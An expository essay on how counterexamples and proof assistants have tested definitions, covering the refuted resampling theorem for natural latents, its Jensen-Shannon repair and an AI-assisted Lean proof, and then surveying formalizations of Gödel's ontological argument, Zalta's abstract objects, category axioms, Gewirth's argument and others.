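The proof that these conditions are sufficient assumes that Bob's latent is a mediator, so everything X₁ and X₂ have in common passes through it. Alice can determine a natural latent from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Unlike Filan's bottle-cap definition of an optimizer, this definition comes with a theorem, so a counterexample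 would have to show an error in the proof.

### What "approximately" means

Hardly anything in the world meets the two conditions exactly. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch is usually enough to tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, but not if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, where a bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip.

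Their general measure of error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. This is the average penalty for making predictions with Q when the truth is P. To find out how badly a latent violates a condition, one constructs the distribution that would satisfy the condition exactly and calculates the divergence from the actual distribution to it.

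The order of P and Q matters. Suppose an optimistic engineer gives a bridge a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing this year and a pessimistic one gives it a 1% chance. Their distributions over "stands" and "collapses" are (1 − 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁹) and (0.99, 0.01). If the optimist is right, the KL divergence of the pessimist's forecast from the truth is about 0.010 nats. If the pessimist is right, the divergence of the optimist's forecast is about 0.151 nats, fifteen times as large, because the optimist considered a collapse almost impossible. If the optimist had said 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹, the larger divergence would rise to about 2.25 nats and the smaller one would stay at about 0.010.

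*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had already shown this sensitivity to rare events in 2024. It considers two agents whose predictions are nearly the same. X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million bits each. One agent is almost sure that the strings are identical, the other is almost sure that they are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between the agents is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million. For the agent who expects identical strings, the whole string is very nearly a natural latent. For the other agent, the empty latent, which contains no information, has an error of about a billionth of a bit. The two agents' concepts therefore differ by a million bits, so no theorem can guarantee that a small KL divergence between agents implies similar natural latents.

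The post discusses changing the error measure, adding a requirement to the definition, or assuming that both agents model one true distribution. It gives KL divergence's connections with information theory and thermodynamics as a reason to keep that measure. Some readers accepted the calculation but doubted that the case was a problem, much as people disagree about whether the thermostat is one. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can rightly overturn a researcher's whole picture of the brain, so a 50-bit update may replace one set of concepts with another.

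### The resampling theorem

The theorem that failed in 2025 came from a weaker version of the redundancy condition. Suppose a mirror fogs up below a certain temperature, and a person gets goosebumps below roughly the same temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, the goosebumps add almost no information about the temperature, and vice versa, but you can't determine the exact temperature from either. Wentworth and Lorell call the temperature in this kind of case a *stochastic* natural latent. The simpler variable "cold or not", which you can determine from either the mirror or the skin, is a *deterministic* natural latent.

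Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Four months later they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

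That proof began with a move called resampling. In the example, we forget the real temperature and draw a new one at random from those that go with the mirror's current state. The new temperature depends only on the mirror, so one redundancy condition now holds exactly. We would expect the goosebumps to be nearly as good a guide to the new temperature as they were to the old one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed to prove this in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They argued that if both redundancy errors are at most ε before resampling, the remaining one is at most 9ε afterwards. Their proof had three steps.

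1. Dilute the latent. Keep Λ with some small probability t, and otherwise replace it with a fixed, uninformative symbol. This multiplies every error by t, so any counterexample would give another with errors as small as one likes. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace D(P‖Q) with 2Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))². The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, an ordinary straight-line distance between lists of square roots.
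3. Use geometry. A path of three legs, each no longer than √(ε/2), connects the two distributions whose distance is wanted. The total is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling it gives 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen, one of the first to comment, wrote that the dilution step "feels like magic" and that this made him suspicious. The post also included a numerical search for the worst case, which found a ratio of about 8, just under the proved limit. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* suggested that a better proof might lower the limit to 4.

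### A counterexample mistaken for a rounding error

Gillen and Alfred Harwood took up that suggestion as a project with Dovetail. They read the proof carefully and felt confident in every step. Before trying to improve the bound, they wanted numerical evidence that a better one existed, so they searched for distributions that made the ratio as large as possible. One distribution gave a ratio above 10, which the theorem ruled out.

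Neither team believed such results at first. One of the two searchers spent a full day looking for a bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. The suspicion was reasonable because the violations involved very small probabilities, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so it rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ to 1.

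To settle the question, Gillen and Harwood recalculated the example with sympy, a program that can work to any chosen number of digits, and the violation remained. Harwood and Gillen (2026) report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that sympy itself had a bug that occasionally lost precision, and that they later switched to Mathematica.

Their example had several parameters, but a simpler one shows what goes wrong. A building has two fire alarms. The hall alarm rings only when there is a fire. The kitchen alarm also rings when there is a fire, but it gives false alarms as often as real ones. Let p be the small probability of a fire, and let the latent be whether there is one.

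| What happens | Probability | Hall alarm | Kitchen alarm | Fire | Fire, redrawn from the kitchen alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 2p | silent | silent | no | no |
| False alarm | p | silent | rings | no | coin toss |
| Fire | p | rings | rings | yes | coin toss |

Before resampling, the hall alarm predicts fires perfectly, so its error is zero. When the kitchen alarm rings, a fire is as likely as not, so its error is 2p ln 2, or about 1.39p. After resampling, the kitchen alarm's error is zero, and only the hall alarm's needs checking. Half of the false alarms now count as fires. Someone who knows only that the hall alarm is silent gives such a fire a probability of about p/2, whereas someone who also hears the kitchen alarm gives it ½. Each such fire adds a penalty of ln(1/p), the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, and the total error is about p × (½ ln(1/p)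 + 0.15).

For p = 10⁻¹², the new error is 10.1 times the old one, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 9. For p = 10⁻⁹⁰, it is 75 times the old one, and the ratio grows without limit as p shrinks. The theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible, but giving the missing combinations tiny enough probabilities barely changes these figures. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood likewise strengthened their own example until the ratio could be arbitrarily large, so no larger constant in place of 9 would make the theorem true.

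The mistake was in the second step. The Hellinger formula approximates KL divergence only when P(x)/Q(x) is close to 1 for every outcome, and dilution makes both probabilities smaller without changing their ratio. For the engineers' forecasts, the formula gives 0.020 in either order, but the larger of the two KL divergences is 0.151, about seven and a half times as much. Diluting both forecasts a thousandfold gives 0.000020 and 0.000151, so the formula is still wrong by the same factor. Gillen identified the error as a term in the Taylor expansion, the series of ever smaller corrections from which the formula was derived. Wentworth and Lorell first replied, correctly, that this term still shrinks to zero. But it shrinks no faster than the terms they had kept, and after checking further they agreed that the step was invalid.

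### Looking for another measure of error

Wentworth and Lorell were soon more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They tried to simplify the counterexamples to understand them, and at the same time reconsidered whether KL divergence was the right measure of error.

Their first candidate compared only predictions about the observations and ignored the latent, on the grounds that errors should concern things an agent can see. Gillen and Harwood's side of the discussion pointed out, just from reading the definition, that it makes the redundancy conditions trivial. The two distributions in a redundancy condition assign the same probabilities to the observations and differ only in how the latent depends on them. If the latent is ignored, the error is always zero, so every latent would count as perfectly redundant.

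Next they listed three properties they wanted in a measure. The first two were meant to keep errors from growing out of control when one condition is imposed after another. The measure should be a true distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality, and forcing two distributions to satisfy a condition should never move them further apart. The third was that the measure should agree with KL divergence at the actual distribution. Euclidean distance had the first two properties for the redundancy conditions, but they could not obtain the third.

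Meanwhile, they conjectured that if a distribution is modified to satisfy one condition and then another, the KL divergence from the original to the result is at most a constant times the sum of the two separate errors. Lorell refuted the most general version numerically, but not the version for the two redundancy conditions. After an evening's discussion with a language model, they had a short proof of that version, with a constant of 1.

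This lemma holds for the alarms, but the theorem still fails, because the two statements put the distributions in the KL divergence in opposite orders. The lemma averages the penalty over what happens in the actual building, where a fire never occurs while the hall alarm is silent. The theorem averages it over the resampled world, where such fires do occur and each one incurs the huge penalty.

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after the refutation, Lorell published a theorem that uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence instead. It compares both distributions with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

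JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so the penalty for any outcome is at most ln 2, however unlikely the outcome is under one of the distributions. The engineers' forecasts have a JS divergence of about 0.0035 in either order. The square root of the JS divergence is also a true distance.

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the two redundancy errors and ε_med the mediation error, all measured this way. If one resamples from X₁, its redundancy error becomes zero, and the other two errors are at most

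(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

When the original errors all equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same as in the failed theorem. The bounds match because the new proof follows the same three-leg path. The third step of the old proof did not depend on KL divergence, and by itself it proves the 9ε bound on redundancy for squared Hellinger distance. In the alarm example, resampling slightly reduces the JS error, from about 0.43p to 0.39p, however small p is.

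JS divergence also deals with the 2024 counterexample. It puts the agents with the million-bit strings almost 1 bit apart, which is the maximum, so they no longer count as nearly agreeing. But Lorell thought the new measure looked somewhat ad hoc and was not sure whether to adopt it throughout the theory. A commenter objected that KL divergence is asymmetric for a reason, since it measures the information lost when a false distribution is used to model a true one, and that anyone who wants it to be symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another asked what this means for beliefs, where neither distribution has to be the true one.

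A different commenter tested the new JS theorem by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a program that adjusts probabilities step by step to maximize the violation. The program found no counterexample, but the commenter had not read the code. The first version soon produced only error values, and Claude fixed this by keeping every probability at or above 10⁻¹⁰. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio in the alarm example is only 8.4, so the same restriction could have hidden the failure of the original theorem. The proof is a much better reason to believe the JS theorem than this search.

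### The larger theorem and its Lean proof

The refutation left open whether a stochastic natural latent always implies a nearly equally good deterministic one. The proof of that claim had depended on resampling, but the claim could still be true under KL divergence. Gillen and Harwood spent the following months trying to prove or refute it.

Two deterministic latents are always available, as Harwood explained in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error equals the information that X₁ and X₂ share. A latent that copies one observation is a perfect mediator, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about that observation once you know the other. For binary variables, the better of these two was often close to the best deterministic latent that a numerical search found. The best stochastic latent was never much better, and the largest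 ratio between their total errors was about 1.82.

Harwood and Gillen hoped to prove that no stochastic latent could do much better than the constant and copying latents. A commenter showed that this fails for larger variables. In the counterexample, two strings of 2k bits have identical first halves and random, unrelated second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, whereas the constant and copying latents each have an error of k bits. The counterexample removed one route to the theorem but did not refute the theorem, since the shared half is itself deterministic. Harwood and Gillen said in January 2026 that an automated prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

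It took seven months. Lorell announced a Lean proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of trying different ways to have AI models formalize the problem and search for a proof. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times the total error of any stochastic latent. The total error is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. These errors are conditional mutual informations and entropies, which are KL divergences in another form, so the larger theorem is true under the original error measure.

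The first proof gave C = 1,771. In the discussion that followed, contributors using AI models reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and one of them proved a bound for any number of observables. Lorell expected the true value to be about 1.84, which kept appearing in numerical tests. Somebody then showed that it is at least 1.948, so those tests had not found the worst case.

Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, calling it unfit for human company, and one commenter worried that the AI might have proved something other than the intended theorem. Another participant had independently formalized the conjecture without AI before the announcement. With a small amount of connecting code, Lorell's result also proves this version. The participant ran the combined proof through a checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat. Any mistake in the statement would now have to be in the human-written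 formalization, which is short enough to read, and nobody has to trust an AI model's report on its own work.

Readers have so far learned little about natural latents from the proof. Somebody asked whether the proof was so hard because an intermediate theory was missing or because the conjecture itself was unnatural, and Lorell had no idea. The theorem has C = 96 when the true value is near 2, so the proof is probably roundabout. Lakatos valued proofs for breaking a conjecture into parts that people can examine, and nobody has yet broken this conjecture down that way.

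A smaller exchange after the announcement was closer to what Lakatos described. One participant wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error would be no larger than the stochastic one's, and only the redundancy error could grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 refuted it with a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a copy of it that is sometimes wrong, and let the stochastic latent reveal X 1% of the time and otherwise show a blank. The constant latent exceeds the permitted mediation error by about 1%, and every other deterministic latent has at least 100 times the stochastic latent's redundancy error. Revealing X less often can make this factor arbitrarily large.

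The model also generated an explanation for the failure: a stochastic latent can switch at random between two deterministic ones and so achieve any compromise between their errors, which a deterministic latent cannot do. Allowing any fixed amount of extra mediation error removes this counterexample. The participant agreed that the stronger version was false and said they were already considering a weakened one.

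### Did the counterexample change a definition?

The counterexample did not change the definition of a natural latent, which still consists of mediation and redundancy. The translation theorem for Alice and Bob never relied on resampling. An update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* withdraws only the claim that considering only deterministic latents loses no generality, and the Lean proof has since restored that claim for finite observables.

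The counterexample changed the meaning of "approximately" in one theorem. Resampling can increase the KL error without limit but not the JS error, so anyone who uses resampling has to choose a suitable measure. Lemma-incorporation would have been another option. The broken step needed P(x)/Q(x) to stay near 1, and a theorem restricted to distributions with a fixed limit on that ratio would have been true under KL divergence, but it would have excluded the rare events that cause the problem. Changing the measure kept those events in the theory and reduced their influence.

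For the larger theorem, only the proof had to change. Lakatos would have called the alarms a local counterexample, since they refute a lemma but not the theorem. This was not yet clear in October 2025, when Wentworth and Lorell seriously considered replacing the error measure throughout their theory. JS divergence may still be the better choice for other reasons, such as the million-bit strings. But the failure of the resampling proof was weaker evidence against KL divergence than it seemed at the time.

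The case supports the claim that searches can catch errors people miss, because Gillen and Harwood had read the proof closely and believed it until numerical results contradicted it. It gives less support to the idea that finding counterexamples is the slow part. Both teams had found violations and set them aside, so better arithmetic, or more willingness to believe the search, would have saved more time than a faster search. We know about this case because its participants were unusually open about their mistakes, and we can't infer from it how many other theorems in agent theory would fail a similar search, or how often such a failure would lead to a better definition.

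## Formalization projects in which definitions had to change

The counterexample to the resampling theorem did not change the definition of a natural latent. Some other formalization projects did change a definition, but they are easy to overcount because people rewrite a definition not only when it covers the wrong objects, but also when it covers the right ones in a form that is awkward for the proof assistant.

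A revised definition changes the concept if some object satisfies one version and not the other. Otherwise, it changes only the encoding. Often a project leaves the definition as it is and adds a hypothesis to a theorem instead.

### Gödel's definition of an essence

The logician Kurt Gödel worked for decades on a formal argument that God exists, and wrote out a version in 1970. It is an ontological argument, one that tries to derive God's existence from definitions and general principles alone. Its one undefined term is "positive", which applies to properties, and a being is God-like if it has every positive property. One property necessarily implies another if, in every possible world, everything with the first also has the second. Five of the argument's premises and definitions matter here:

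- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- A property is an essence of x if it necessarily implies every property that x has.
- An object has necessary existence if each of its essences has an instance in every possible world.
- Necessary existence is positive.

In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", the definition of an essence is

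φ Ess x ≡ ∀ψ [ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))].

In 2013 the prover LEO-II derived a contradiction from Gödel's axioms. The contradiction comes from the empty property, which nothing can have. For example, nothing can be different from itself.

1. Since nothing has the empty property in any world, it is vacuously true that everything with the empty property has ψ, whatever ψ is. The empty property is therefore an essence of every object.
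2. An object with necessary existence would need all its essences to have instances. The empty property has none, so nothing has necessary existence in any world.
3. Necessary existence is therefore a property that nothing can have, and like the empty property it necessarily implies every property.
4. Necessary existence is positive, so everything it implies is positive. Being different from oneself and being identical to oneself are then both positive. Each is the negation of the other, which contradicts the first premise.

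The derivation never mentions God-likeness. Anything follows from inconsistent axioms, so Gödel's also prove that God does not exist.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's 2014 paper *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* gives run times for the search. LEO-II needed about 7.5 seconds when given only the premises and definitions that these four steps use, but ran out of time when given all eight premises and definitions in the argument. Someone whose prover finds no contradiction in a whole theory should therefore also test parts of it.

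Dana Scott, to whom Gödel had shown some notes in 1970, used a slightly different definition:

φ Ess x ≡ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ [ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))].

With the extra conjunct φ(x), a property can be an essence of an object only if the object has that property. No object has the empty property, so it is no longer an essence of anything, and the derivation fails at step 1.

This blocks one contradiction but doesn't rule out others. To rule those out, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo ran the model finder Nitpick on Scott's version, and in about seven seconds it found a model that satisfies every axiom. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument*, describe a model with one world and one object, small enough to check by hand. It has only two properties, one that the object has and one that it lacks, and the first is positive. The object has every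 positive property, so it is God-like. Its only essence is the property it has, which has an instance in the only world, so the object has necessary existence. The axioms are therefore consistent, though not necessarily plausible.

### Who repaired it, and when

Scott added the conjunct in the early 1970s because it seemed natural, so LEO-II did not prompt the repair. He did not know that the axioms were inconsistent without it. Gödel may have left it out by mistake, since Kanckos and Lethen have found it in his earlier notes. Robert Adams also came close to the problem in 1995. He remarked that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything and that undesirable conclusions followed, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

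The prover's contribution was to show why the conjunct is needed. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* that understanding LEO-II's output was slow and required them to rebuild the refutation in Isabelle. Their readable version appeared in 2016, three years after the discovery. The flaw seems to have been minor but previously unreported. In the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi* (Benzmueller, 2022), the mathematician Timothy Chow called it a "minor, fixable bug", and Christoph Benzmüller replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had reported it before LEO-II.

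As an alternative to Scott's conjunct, Benzmüller and Scott tried leaving the definition of an essence as it was and changing "necessarily implies" so that the empty property implies nothing. The main argument still works, but Nitpick found two models of the smallest size at the point where it had found one for Scott's repair. The additional model has one world and one object, which does not exist in that world and is not God-like, and the empty property is positive. Gödel had written in a footnote that a combination of any number of positive properties is positive, and adding this as an axiom removes the unwanted model.

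Both repairs are consistent, so the choice between them depends on what an essence is supposed to be. The second excludes one awkward property by name, which is close to monster-barring. Scott's repair states something most people would have said about essences anyway, so it seems the better definition.

A dispute about the repaired axioms shows the same division of labour. The provers confirmed that these axioms imply modal collapse, which means that whatever is true is necessarily true, so if it is raining in Vienna, it could not have been dry. Critics regard this as the most serious objection to the argument, and some have altered the axioms to avoid it, while Benzmüller and Scott think that Gödel probably wanted it. The provers did settle a smaller objection from several philosophers, that the argument relies on S5, a strong logic of necessity. They showed that a weaker logic called KB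 is enough. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo conclude that discussing the concepts and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

The clearest case of a formalization that changed a theory is Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, in metaphysics. The theory distinguishes two ways of having a property, exemplifying it and encoding it. A real detective exemplifies being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, who is a detective only according to the stories, encodes it. The theory assumes that for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet that condition.

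Philosophers already knew that this assumption can lead to a contradiction. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let k be the abstract object that encodes only K. If k exemplifies K, then k encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so k does not exemplify K. If k does not exemplify K, then k encodes a property it does not exemplify, so k exemplifies K. Zalta's theory avoided the contradiction by barring claims about encoding from the formulas that define properties.

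Daniel Kirchner discovered a gap in this rule while representing the theory in Isabelle. The rule did not look inside phrases of the form "the y such that …". Consider the property of being an x for which the following holds:

the y such that (y is x, and x encodes a property it does not exemplify) is red or not red.

If x meets the condition in brackets, the phrase refers to x, and x is either red or not red. If x does not meet it, the phrase refers to nothing, and the whole claim is false in Zalta's theory. The property is therefore equivalent to K, and the paradox returns.

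The repair was to stop assuming that every such formula defines a property. This is a change of concept by the test above, because the old theory included properties that the new one does not. Zalta, whose theory it was, accepted the change and worked with Kirchner on the new version. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) say in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that trying out variations of the axioms in Isabelle led to an evolution of the theory.

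Kirchner also had to make sure that results came from Zalta's theory and not from the way it was encoded. Isabelle has no built-in notion of necessity, so a user has to construct one, for example by defining "necessarily p" as "p is true at every possible world". A proof can then use facts about this construction that the theory's axioms do not imply. Kirchner and colleagues call theorems that depend on such facts artifactual theorems. To prevent them, they first use the construction to prove the theory's axioms and rules of inference, and then allow later proofs to use only those.

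For simple logics of necessity this is only a precaution, because logicians have proved that everything true in the construction also follows from the axioms. Nobody has proved this for Zalta's theory. Agent theorists face the same risk whenever they encode agents as a convenient object, such as a table of inputs and outputs. A prover may then refute a definition using a feature of tables that agents do not share.

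### Arrows that do not exist

Benzmüller and Scott found a similar flaw in a textbook when they tested axioms for categories in Isabelle. A category consists of arrows, some of which join end to end. Every arrow f has a start s(f) and an end t(f), which are themselves arrows of a trivial kind that lead nowhere. Peter Freyd and Andre Scedrov's 1990 textbook has axioms that include these:

- "f then g" exists exactly when t(f) = s(g).
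- t(s(f)) = s(f).
- "s(f) then f" is equal to f.

Joining two arrows that do not meet gives an undefined result. Let u be such a result, and suppose that the axioms apply to it as they do to any other arrow. The second axiom gives t(s(u)) = s(u), so by the first axiom "s(u) then u" exists. By the third, "s(u) then u" is u itself, so u exists. The axioms therefore require any two arrows to join, which happens only in a very special kind of category.

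Freyd and Scedrov presumably meant the axioms to apply only to arrows that exist, and on that reading the argument fails. Benzmüller and Scott called the flaw a minor technical issue. They modified the axioms slightly and used the provers to confirm that the result was equivalent to a set Scott had proposed in the 1970s. The concept of a category did not change, because mathematicians already agreed on which things are categories and could use that agreement to tell which version of the axioms was right. A definition of "agent" could not be corrected this way, because people disagree about which things are agents, even in cases as simple as a thermostat.

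### Gewirth's argument about purposive agents

The moral philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from agency alone. He calls anyone who acts on some purpose a "prospective purposive agent". Such an agent regards its purpose as good and needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so it must regard those as good too. Gewirth infers that the agent has to claim a right to them, and that every other agent has the same right.

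Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalized this in Isabelle. To obtain a valid proof they had to add several premises, on which they comment in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GewirthArgument*:

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one, so anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is also one from everybody else's.
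- If something is possible and is necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be the case.
- Freedom and well-being are possible for everyone and guaranteed for no one.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assessed these additions themselves and called the issues minor. Gewirth's text supports one addition, the principle that "ought implies *ought to* can", which the proof needed because the familiar "ought implies can" was not enough. Gewirth had written that a person with a duty ought to be free to carry it out. They describe the premise about goodness as the weakest they could find that makes the proof work.

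Most of the argument's moral content seems to come from that premise. Under it, whatever is necessarily good for one agent ought to be the case, but the obligation does not belong to anyone in particular. An egoist could agree that my well-being is good for me and still deny that anyone else ought to protect it. Philosophers have argued about Gewirth's reasoning for decades, and the formalization at least gives them a specific premise to debate.

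The premise about interference oddly implies that if a drought makes well-being impossible for a farmer, somebody is interfering with the farmer. Nitpick's checks cannot detect this problem, because they test only whether the premises are consistent. The premises are consistent, though once well-being is no longer guaranteed, a model needs at least two possible worlds, one with well-being and one without. The checks also need some care, since on the background logic alone Nitpick found a model, while another model finder, Nunchaku, found none.

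Fuenmayor and Benzmüller strengthened one premise for technical rather than ethical reasons. Most of the premises have to hold only from the speaker's point of view, in the world where they speak. The interference premise has to hold in every possible world, because with the weaker form their tools could neither prove nor refute the argument. The theorem therefore depends on a stronger assumption than Gewirth may have needed.

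The project neither changed nor tested the definition of an agent. "Acts on a purpose" is an undefined term, so a user could declare that it applies to a thermostat. The theory would then imply that the thermostat has a right to freedom and well-being.

### Rewriting a definition to suit the software

Schemes are the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, and Kevin Buzzard and colleagues had to define them in Lean more than once because objects that mathematicians treat as the same can be different in Lean. For example, extending the whole numbers to allow division by 2, and then by 3, gives the same fractions as allowing division by 6 straight away, so mathematicians treat the two number systems as one. In Lean they are different objects because their constructions differ, and a lemma about one does not automatically apply to the other.

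When the team tried to prove that the standard examples of schemes satisfy their definition, they found that they had proved a key lemma for one particular construction but needed it for another. They restated the lemma for any number system with the right properties, however constructed, and rebuilt the definition around it. A later version used Lean's library for category theory. A stuck proof can reveal that a definition is missing a condition, but every version here describes the same schemes, and the difficulty came from how Lean works.

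The formalization of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem changed even less. This theorem, from 1944, states that if someone's preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms, that person acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. It is one of the main reasons agent theorists describe agents by utility functions. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proved it in Lean from the textbook axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

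Under the independence axiom, if you prefer lottery p to lottery q, you also prefer a mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and r. Li wrote the axiom as two clauses, one for strict preference and one for indifference, and proved that this version is equivalent to the usual one. Lean also requires a proof that the weight lies between 0 and 1 each time two lotteries are mixed. These are changes in how the theory is encoded. Li thinks the work clarified some boundary cases, but the best-known objection to independence, the Allais paradox, comes from experiments in which many people's choices violate the axiom.

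Jesse Alama's formalization of Euler's polyhedron formula is harder to classify. Alama proved the formula in 2008 with the proof assistant Mizar, following Henri Poincaré's algebraic proof, which Lakatos discusses. The formalization defines a polyhedron as a table recording which corners lie on which edges and which edges lie on which faces. The theorem requires, among other things, that every closed loop of edges be the boundary of some set of faces. This excludes Lakatos's picture frame, because a loop around the hole does not bound any set of faces.

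A table of this kind is convenient for a computer, but the new definition also covers different objects from the old one. It does not mention flat faces or solid shapes, and it works in any number of dimensions. This change came from Poincaré's proof rather than from Mizar. The proof supplied the condition on loops, which is therefore a proof-generated concept and was about a century old when Alama formalized it.

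### When only a hypothesis changes

An actor-critic algorithm trains two components together. The critic learns to predict reward, and the actor adjusts behaviour according to those predictions. Neuroscientists use such algorithms as models of learning in the brain and cite theorems stating that the learning converges. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* (Yang, 2026) showed that one widely cited theorem is false as people usually restate it, because they leave out the assumption that the learned values stay bounded.

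A toy rule, much simpler than Yang's example, shows why boundedness matters. At step n, the rule subtracts x³/n from a number x that should settle at 0. Every step moves x in the right direction, and the steps shrink over time if x stays within bounds. But if x starts at 10, the first step takes it to 10 − 1,000 = −990, and the second takes it to about 485 million. Each overshoot is larger than the last, so x never settles.

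Yang's system checked the corrected theorem in Lean, though two of the supporting results still rest on assumptions proved elsewhere. People who apply the theorem now have to check that the values stay bounded. This is close to lemma-incorporation, but it restricts the theorem without changing any definition, including that of learning.

Most of the mistakes reported in Garg (2026), on *ECONCSLIB*, are also of this kind. *ECONCSLIB* is a library of papers in economics and computer science that an AI model has translated into Lean under Garg's supervision. By June 2026 it held 11 complete papers and 3 partial ones. Garg reports several small mistakes but no fatal ones.

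One paper studies rating systems that blend an item's ratings with a prior guess about its quality, and states that a certain change to the system strictly reduces the variance of the score. This fails for an item that every customer likes, because its ratings never vary and the variance is already zero. The theorem needs the added assumption that the chance of a good rating is strictly between 0 and 1. In another paper, a printed bound seems to lack a factor of 2, but a corrected bound, verified in Lean, still supports the paper's main conclusion.

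Stuck proofs were a poor guide to errors in these papers, because the AI model sometimes got stuck when it had misread a paper that was correct. It once wrote long detours to avoid dividing by zero because it had not noticed that the paper's assumptions already ruled this out. Several times it stalled trying to prove that a statement always holds, when the paper claimed only that it holds with probability 1.

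Provers can also show that a premise is unnecessary. Kirchner and colleagues recall that Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta reconstructed an ontological argument by Anselm of Canterbury with three premises, and that a prover then derived the conclusion from only one of them. A result like this doesn't change the definitions, but critics can learn from it which premise to attack.

### A formalization that left the definitions alone

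*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) is the project closest to agent theory. It uses Lean to formalize games between programs that read each other's source code. Like the agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, these programs act on what they can prove about each other, but here the search for proofs is limited. The library contains nine such programs and a theorem about the outcome of each of the 45 pairings, including each program against itself. An AI system later reproved 40 of these theorems by itself.

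The project found that when people choose which program to send into a Prisoner's Dilemma, there are many equilibria in which the programs cooperate, although the ordinary game has none. Its main results do not include a revised definition. This is not very surprising, because the players were programs from the start, and programs are exact. The disputed concepts of agent theory, such as what counts as having a goal, do not come up.

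### Which projects get written up

| Project | What changed | Kind of change | Basis for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's argument | an object must have its own essences | concept | Scott's intuition, decades before the contradiction came to light |
| Abstract objects | some formulas no longer define properties | concept | the paradox, and agreement from the theory's author |
| Categories | treatment of undefined arrows | wording of axioms | the accepted concept of a category |
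| Gewirth's argument | several added premises | hypotheses, one made stronger for the software | the formalizers' judgement and some of Gewirth's text |
| Schemes | lemma and definition restated | encoding | the accepted concept of a scheme |
| Polyhedron formula | tables replace solids | concept | Poincaré's proof |
| Rational choice | independence split into two clauses | encoding | proof of equivalence |
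| Actor-critic learning | values must stay bounded | hypothesis | counterexample and corrected proof |
| Library of papers | small corrections to theorems | hypotheses and bounds | corrected proofs |
| Games between programs | no definition among the main results | none | – |

The concept changed in three of these ten projects. In two of the three, someone had supplied the new definition long before a computer was involved. Only Kirchner's paradox was discovered during a formalization and led to a new concept.

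Even this count probably exaggerates how often such changes happen, because finding a flaw in a definition is usually more worth publishing than finding none. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's work, which found a contradiction in Gödel's argument for God, received press coverage around the world. The projects on rational choice and on games between programs changed no concept, but each had another selling point, such as being the first of its kind. An unsuccessful search for flaws in an obscure definition would have no such selling point.

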